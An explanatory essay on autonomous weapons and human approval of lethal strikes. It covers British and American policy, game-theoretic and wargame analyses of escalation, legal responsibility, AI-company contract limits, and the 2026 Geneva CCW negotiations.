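In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British defence ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose targets (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required", because its adversaries won't care about having one.

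Carns based his argument on what adversaries would do, not on British operators being too slow. He said that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them, and that his views were consistent with government policy. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but this doesn't have to mean approving each attack, so his views can be consistent with it. In 2024 Britain told the United Nations that it had no weapons that operate without such involvement and did not intend to develop any. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, told the newspaper that removing humans from targeting would not break an explicit British commitment but could strain the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians.

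Britain's official wording has not changed so far. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, has since told Parliament that humans must be involved when forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets. The aviation site MiGFlug, in *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, claims that Britain's 2026 Defence Investment Plan lets at least some weapons make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. If so, British practice may have changed even though the official wording has not. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that the plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

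### A game for two states

Whether it is better to delegate firing decisions to software depends partly on how much time people have to check them. Suppose a defence's software proposes forty shots, four of them mistakes, and a person who checks a shot can always tell whether it is a mistake. If there is time to check all forty, human approval is better, because the defence fires the same 36 good shots and none of the bad ones. If there is time to check only twenty, approval allows 18 good shots on average, while delegating allows 36 good shots and four bad ones. Delegating is then better only if the harm from one bad shot is less than the benefit of four and a half good ones. That may be true over an empty sea, but not if a bad shot could bring another country into the war.

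A rival's choice affects how much time people have to check decisions. If countries A and B both keep human approval, fighting may be slow enough for people to check everything. If B delegates approval to machines, A may have to hurry. The table gives two sets of payoffs for A, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's choice | B's choice | Speed decides the war | Mistakes cost more than speed gains |
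|---|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | Keep approval | 3 | 4 |
| Delegate | Keep approval | 4 | 3 |
| Keep approval | Delegate | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | Delegate | 2 | 2 |

When speed decides the war, A does better by delegating, whether B keeps approval (4 instead of 3) or delegates too (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2, although both would have had 3 if they had kept approval. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in this case the argument about speed is right.

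When mistakes do more damage, A's best choice is to do whatever B does. Both can keep human approval indefinitely, because neither gains by changing alone. But fear that the other will delegate can still push them into delegating. With these numbers, A should keep approval only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being the only one to wait would mean a crushing defeat, worth −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. A false belief that the other side has already delegated could be enough to make both delegate.

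Verification can provide that confidence. It can also make restraint possible when speed decides the war, because each country can keep human approval as long as the other does and drop it if the other stops. If the payoffs are monthly and run for two years, each country gets 72 when both keep approval. If A secretly delegates and B finds out after three months and does the same, A gets only 54. If B takes 18 months to find out, A gets 84, more than it would by keeping approval. If A's advantage could win the war in its first hour, finding out afterwards would not help B.

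We have little direct evidence about which payoffs are realistic. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. They found that the remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages that fully autonomous opponents could exploit. This supports delegating decisions to machines in small battles between vehicles. But driving a vehicle remotely takes much more communication than approving its shots. The result also depends on the rules and statistics the researchers put into the game.

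An article from CSIS, the Washington research institute, disputes the first premise of the argument about speed. It contends that human judgement will become more critical as armies adopt AI, because commanders will have to deal with surprises and unintended consequences. A side that quickly destroys the wrong things may be worse off than a slower one. The objection is convincing for decisions about a campaign, but when a ship has only seconds to stop a missile, a better decision is useless if it comes too late.

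### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missiles and warships, but Scharre points out that AI systems are hard to count, and human approval is even harder to verify. The only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a setting, as with the harbour gun that has two modes. The drone's owner can change that setting after the inspectors leave or in the first minute of a war.

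Reading the code would help inspectors only if they also knew that every vehicle runs that version. Few states would let them read it, since a rival with a copy could search it for weaknesses, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. Watching an exercise is not much better, because inspectors may be unable to tell whether an operator considers each shot or approves everything.

A drone's hardware gives some clues about whether a human approves its attacks. A drone with neither an antenna nor a cable can't receive approval in flight, although having an antenna doesn't prove that anyone gives it. States could also agree on limits that are easier to check, such as how many armed drones may patrol near a border. This wouldn't show who approves their attacks, but it would limit the damage if nobody does.

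Competition can also reduce human control long before any battle, by shortening the time for tests. US defense secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", Lawfare reports. He was talking about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and a rival's faster adoption doesn't give an operator less time to decide. Scharre warns that such haste could put unsafe systems into service. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces can cut tests even when they aren't racing a rival.

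### From flash crash to flash war

On 6 May 2010 an American fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program set its pace by how much everyone else was trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume of trading and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other buyers withdrew, and the main share indices lost another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes before rebounding almost as quickly, all without any program needing to malfunction.

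Scharre fears a similar "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another faster than anyone can stop them. For example, two groups of armed drones might patrol a disputed strait, each set to answer every shot with two. One side's software mistakes a flare for a shot and fires once. The other side fires two shots, the first side fires four, and after ten rounds the two sides have fired 1,023 shots. If each round takes a second, that takes about ten seconds. If a person had to approve each round and took a minute to do so, someone would have time to check whether the flare was a shot.

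Such an exchange grows because of how the two sets of rules interact, which tests of either group alone might miss. Speed alone doesn't make it grow. If each shot drew half a shot in reply on average, there would be about two shots in all, however fast the drones reacted.

The comparison with markets fails in several ways. On the day of the crash, the futures exchange's computer halted trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Regulators later added automatic pauses for individual shares, known as circuit breakers. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre notes that battlefields have no such protection. A market regulator can impose a pause on every trader, but states at war have no shared authority that could do the same, and one of them may benefit from a pause by bringing up more weapons. Exchanges were also able to cancel thousands of the day's most absurd trades after the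 fact, which is impossible with deaths in combat.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, whereas a trading program can resell the same contract in a fraction of a second. The drones in the strait could start a war in ten seconds, but a large war could move at that speed only if governments had also authorised missiles, ships and aircraft elsewhere to join in automatically. Scharre writes that combat today is fast enough to require automation only in limited areas, such as the close defence of ships and bases.

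### What wargames have found

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, the American research organisation RAND used a game to explore whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. The game, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems.

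In the game, the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, so a setting that affects who approves an attack also became a threat. This is risky because the other side has to notice the change and understand it. The researchers think machines will probably be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The researchers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", according to Wong.

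The conclusions come from a single wargame, and RAND calls the report exploratory. A wargame contains no real autonomous weapons, so how the machines behave depends partly on what the game's designers assume. To show that speed caused the escalation, researchers would have to run similar games that differed only in speed.

In an experiment that its designer describes in War on the Rocks, every group faced the same incident, the shooting down of an aircraft, but some were told that it had a crew and others that it was a drone. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. This fits what Wong saw before the first deaths in her game. It doesn't contradict her finding about speed, because people made the decisions in this experiment and had time to think. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of real operations, adds that governments may be more willing to take provocative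 action when none of their own people are at risk. Drones could therefore make incidents more common but each one less dangerous.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models playing the same roles in a fictional US-China crisis. The models often agreed with the experts but differed significantly on some choices. These differences are a reason not to let such a model run a crisis, but they are weak evidence about drones, whose software doesn't choose national strategy.

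### Measures against an accidental war

One possible rule is that a human must approve the first shot. In the strait, an officer might have recognised the flare, and the patrol would have been delayed only once, by a few seconds. Defense One (2015) contrasts the flash crash with a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. But the captain of the Vincennes also had to approve the first shot, and he approved an attack that destroyed an airliner. The rule also fails if software mistakes a flare for an attack, because the software will treat its own first shot as return fire, which doesn't need approval.

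A limit on automatic retaliation deals with that case. Suppose the side that made the mistake may fire only five shots before a human has to decide. It fires one, the other side answers with two, the first side fires its remaining four, and the other side answers with eight. The exchange stops after 15 shots, although only one side had a limit. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for military AI, modelled on the circuit breakers that pause trading in individual shares.

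The limit puts the side that adopts it at a disadvantage, since eight shots go unanswered until someone decides what to do. An enemy who knew the limit could deliberately exhaust it. The limit should therefore apply to shots at the other side's vehicles and territory, but not to shots that intercept incoming weapons. Then a ship could keep defending itself against missiles while its officers worked out whether they were at war.

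A state can adopt such a limit without trusting or inspecting its rival, which is especially useful because software is so hard to verify. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop exercise by two American research institutions took a similar view of rules to stop uncrewed craft from colliding. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

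Channels between governments are slower but can prevent an accident from escalating. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, under which their navies followed common rules and met regularly to discuss violations. A similar agreement for drones could include signals meaning "this vehicle is returning to base" and a duty to keep records that both sides could examine after an incident.

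Establishing what happened can take weeks. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed one theory that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. More than three weeks after the strike, the newspaper could still report this only as a theory. There was time to investigate because Latvia and Ukraine were on good terms and no automatic system fired back. Between hostile states, a communication channel would be useful only if their weapons had stopped retaliating before anyone used it.

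## What do law and governments require?

The law of armed conflict binds an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon just as it binds one who fires a rifle, but governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. Some have added their own policies, such as the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, and governments have discussed common rules in Geneva since 2014.

### Before and during an attack

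The first legal check on a new weapon comes long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict a review was.

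The law forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A learned policy doesn't fail this test just because its tactics are surprising. Reviewers need to know what harm it could do and under what conditions, and they might approve a drone defence for the open sea but not for a harbour. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

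The duty to take precautions also governs the choice of weapon, and it requires people to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Suppose an officer has two loitering munitions that are identical except that she can recall only one of them. The duty to choose the less harmful means favours the one she can recall. If she has only the other, she can't cancel the attack after launch, so she has to settle beforehand everything she could otherwise have checked during the flight. The law doesn't ban a weapon for lacking a recall link, but she can lawfully use it in fewer places.

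### Could a court convict anyone?

Someone can be morally responsible for a death without having committed a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine has no intentions and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply merely because her weapon killed civilians. It does apply if she lets one of her officers launch a weapon at a town when he knows the weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers.

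An officer who activates a weapon can be guilty of a war crime if he deliberately uses it to attack civilians. Courts and lawyers have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough to convict. An officer who carelessly launches a poorly tested weapon might therefore escape conviction, although his state may have broken the law and owe compensation. This gap exists for ordinary weapons too, but it matters more when a weapon's mistakes are hard to foresee, because prosecutors then find it harder to prove what the officer knew.

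### When the weapon changes after its review

A legal review covers the version of a weapon that the reviewers saw. If engineers later retrain the weapon's learned policy, someone has to decide whether the result is a new weapon. States have not agreed on how much change makes a weapon new.

Small updates can add up. Suppose a government requires a new review whenever an update changes the policy's choice of target in more than 5 of 100 test situations. Ten updates that each change the choice in one situation could together change it in ten, and none of them would trigger a review. The government could prevent this by comparing every update with the last version that lawyers reviewed, rather than with the previous version.

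The text that states adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026 doesn't solve this problem. An earlier draft called for legal reviews after systems are modified, but the adopted text does not. A week later, Ireland told the preparatory committee that it was disappointed by the removal, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States said the group had lacked time to agree on when and how to review modified systems.

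Norway and France also said the final report lacked limits on changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Measure 36D, which Türkiye had interpreted hours before the adoption, therefore seems to have been dropped or reworded. A state that lets a weapon change its own mission parameters may still violate existing law, but it would not go against an explicit limit in the Geneva text.

### The American directive

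The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgment, undergo realistic testing and pass a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, but the directive contains no general ban on autonomous weapons.

Those officials review a weapon twice. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

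Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided that they target objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against objects;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming.

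A ship's close-in defence gun is therefore exempt, and a supervised group of interceptors that protects a staffed base from drones probably is too. A swarm that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them on its own would need the senior officials' approval. This distinction roughly matches the moral difference between shooting down a drone and attacking a vehicle with people inside.

In a May 2026 Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani still treat the 2023 version of the directive as the basis of American policy. They write that in practice operators must be able to override the system "when necessary". The directive itself is less demanding. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing. A munition that nobody can recall might therefore comply by switching itself off.

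The directive requires a system to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. This goes further than the Geneva text, but the directive is only internal policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and "any lawful use"

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It prohibits the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon refused additional restrictions of this kind and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

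According to Varella, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. Better technology could in principle remove that objection. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Varella, who works for a disarmament group, calls retaliation. A few hours later, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement. But American forces kept using Claude in the war against Iran, and Varella wrote in March that they would reportedly continue until they had phased it out.

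According to Varella, OpenAI's contract bars the department from using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this forbids depends on those other rules. Read literally, the clause might forbid very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than human control. A more generous reading would count the directive's standard as a requirement of human control. Either way, the Pentagon could loosen the clause by changing its own policy, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed in place.

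A defender of the Pentagon can argue that an elected government should decide which lawful weapons its forces use, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation. Some critics of military AI also dislike relying on suppliers to limit its use. Varella cites an article by Jessica Dorsey and four other academics, who argue that companies can't be the final check on unreasonable government demands. A company can change its terms or lose the contract, and a competitor may accept what it refused. A swarm's tactics may also come from a small policy trained for that purpose, which the terms of a general-purpose model such as Claude wouldn't cover.

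### Geneva, 2013 to September 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that human responsibility can't pass to machines. The United States helped draft the principles and still cites them.

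The principles didn't specify what anyone had to build or refrain from building. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more concrete task: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last words left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration. The group met for 30 days over three years. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that the number of countries in favor of moving on to negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

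The September 2026 report recommended that the coming review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Brazil called the report a solid set of elements but regretted that it doesn't recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC said the report mostly restates general principles and gives developers and users too little operational guidance. Even so, all three wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations.

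### Why governments disagree

Governments mainly disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. The American delegation argues that the law already requires human judgment in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war, but it offered no evidence for that benefit. Israel has long held that existing law is enough, and it stressed that the September report doesn't settle what form an instrument should take.

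Austria wants legal clarity because it worries that countries will interpret the law in conflicting ways, and New Zealand wants a treaty to set common obligations and standards. These are good replies to the American argument, because if the law already requires human judgment, writing that down should restrict a law-abiding army very little. The United States can respond that a treaty's wording might turn a flexible duty into a fixed rule.

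According to Mako and Al-Thani, the second American argument is that fixed standards would put the United States at a disadvantage against adversaries who ignore them. This is a reason to care about who joins a treaty and whether anyone can check compliance. The argument is weaker against a rule that an army would want to follow whatever its enemies did, such as not using weapons with unpredictable effects, since these may also hit its own troops.

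The United States has changed its position on the wording slightly. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control", but in September it praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. It also suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could build trust, though each government would choose what to reveal.

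China is further from the treaty camp than its stated support for a ban suggests. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it has defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly. Such a weapon must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what people expect. This definition excludes any drone that has a working off switch or whose software no longer learns, so a ban on these terms might cover no weapon that any state wants to build. China joined the consensus on the much broader characterisation of September 2026, but that text doesn't bind it to ban everything the characterisation covers.

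India wants the discussions to continue within the CCW and objects to "stigmatization of emerging technologies". It says that future rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses, and that states face different security situations. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye called the elements a solid basis for further work. But it doesn't accept that they create duties beyond existing law.

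The ICRC (2026) and the campaigners want a treaty to add prohibitions, above all on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that the September text, then a draft, did not address weapons that target people. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges governments to open negotiations before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. According to Anews, the UN human rights office says that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

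### How many states want a treaty?

The usual figures measure different things:

| States | What they supported | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | A UN committee resolution of October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument | ICRC, via Anews |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, at some point | Stop Killer Robots |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a short time, at the November conference | News reports |
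| Over 70, of which 66 are CCW parties | Negotiations based on the experts' draft text | Stop Killer Robots |

The 163 votes came in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. A year earlier, in resolution 80/57, the General Assembly had only asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The new resolution went further, but it can't oblige any state to negotiate. States that voted for negotiations on an instrument also may not support a binding one.

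### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The proposal didn't win consensus. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and it ended early on 21 November (HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*).

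The parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, the mandate is for states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Yeni Şafak reports that the word "negotiate" was replaced because some delegations objected to it. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

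This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which allowed the group to produce only elements of an instrument. States that write an instrument together and have to agree on every word are negotiating, even if they don't call it that. But a government that dislikes the result can now say it never agreed to negotiate a treaty, and it can still block both the text and its legal status.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open". Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, described the decision as one that nobody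 wanted but everyone could grudgingly live with.

Reports of who opposed what are less reliable than reports of the outcome. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise. The same report lists China and European states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law. France had told the preparatory committee in September that the new mandate could be for negotiations. It may have been willing to negotiate an instrument without wanting it to be binding, which would explain part of the contradiction.

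### Leaving the consensus forum

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". The majority has several ways to go ahead without unanimous agreement.

One route is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the United Nations must convene a conference open to all states. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. By August, 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate, which would be just enough if all of them also supported this route. Article 8 doesn't require the conference to decide by consensus, so states would probably argue next over its rules of procedure.

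States could also write a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The CCW last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. In 2003 it added a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions, which the Guardian report leaves out when it says that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

A separate treaty could be stricter because its supporters wouldn't have to satisfy Russia or the United States, but it wouldn't bind those two countries. Singapore argued in September that a treaty could hardly be effective without the states that have significant autonomous weapons capabilities. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Members may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that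 they would leave the mine treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

Supporters of the mine treaty can reply that it led many countries to destroy their stocks and made mines harder to justify, even for governments that never joined. Autonomy would be harder to stigmatise in this way, because a software setting can't be recognised on sight as a mine can. A ban on weapons that target people would probably create more stigma than a general standard of human control, because investigators could at least ask whether a weapon's target profile included people.

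Leaving Geneva could also split the majority. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but has warned against moving the work elsewhere, and South Korea and India fear competing sets of rules. Stop Killer Robots says the choice of forum matters less than starting negotiations.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows how states can use both forums in turn. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. Russia never joined and the United States signed but did not ratify, though China joined in 2020. If the experts in Geneva have a good text by 2028 and one or two states block it, the majority could do the same. This would only be worthwhile if the text were strong, so the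 majority would have to resist weakening it over the next two years merely to keep every government's support.
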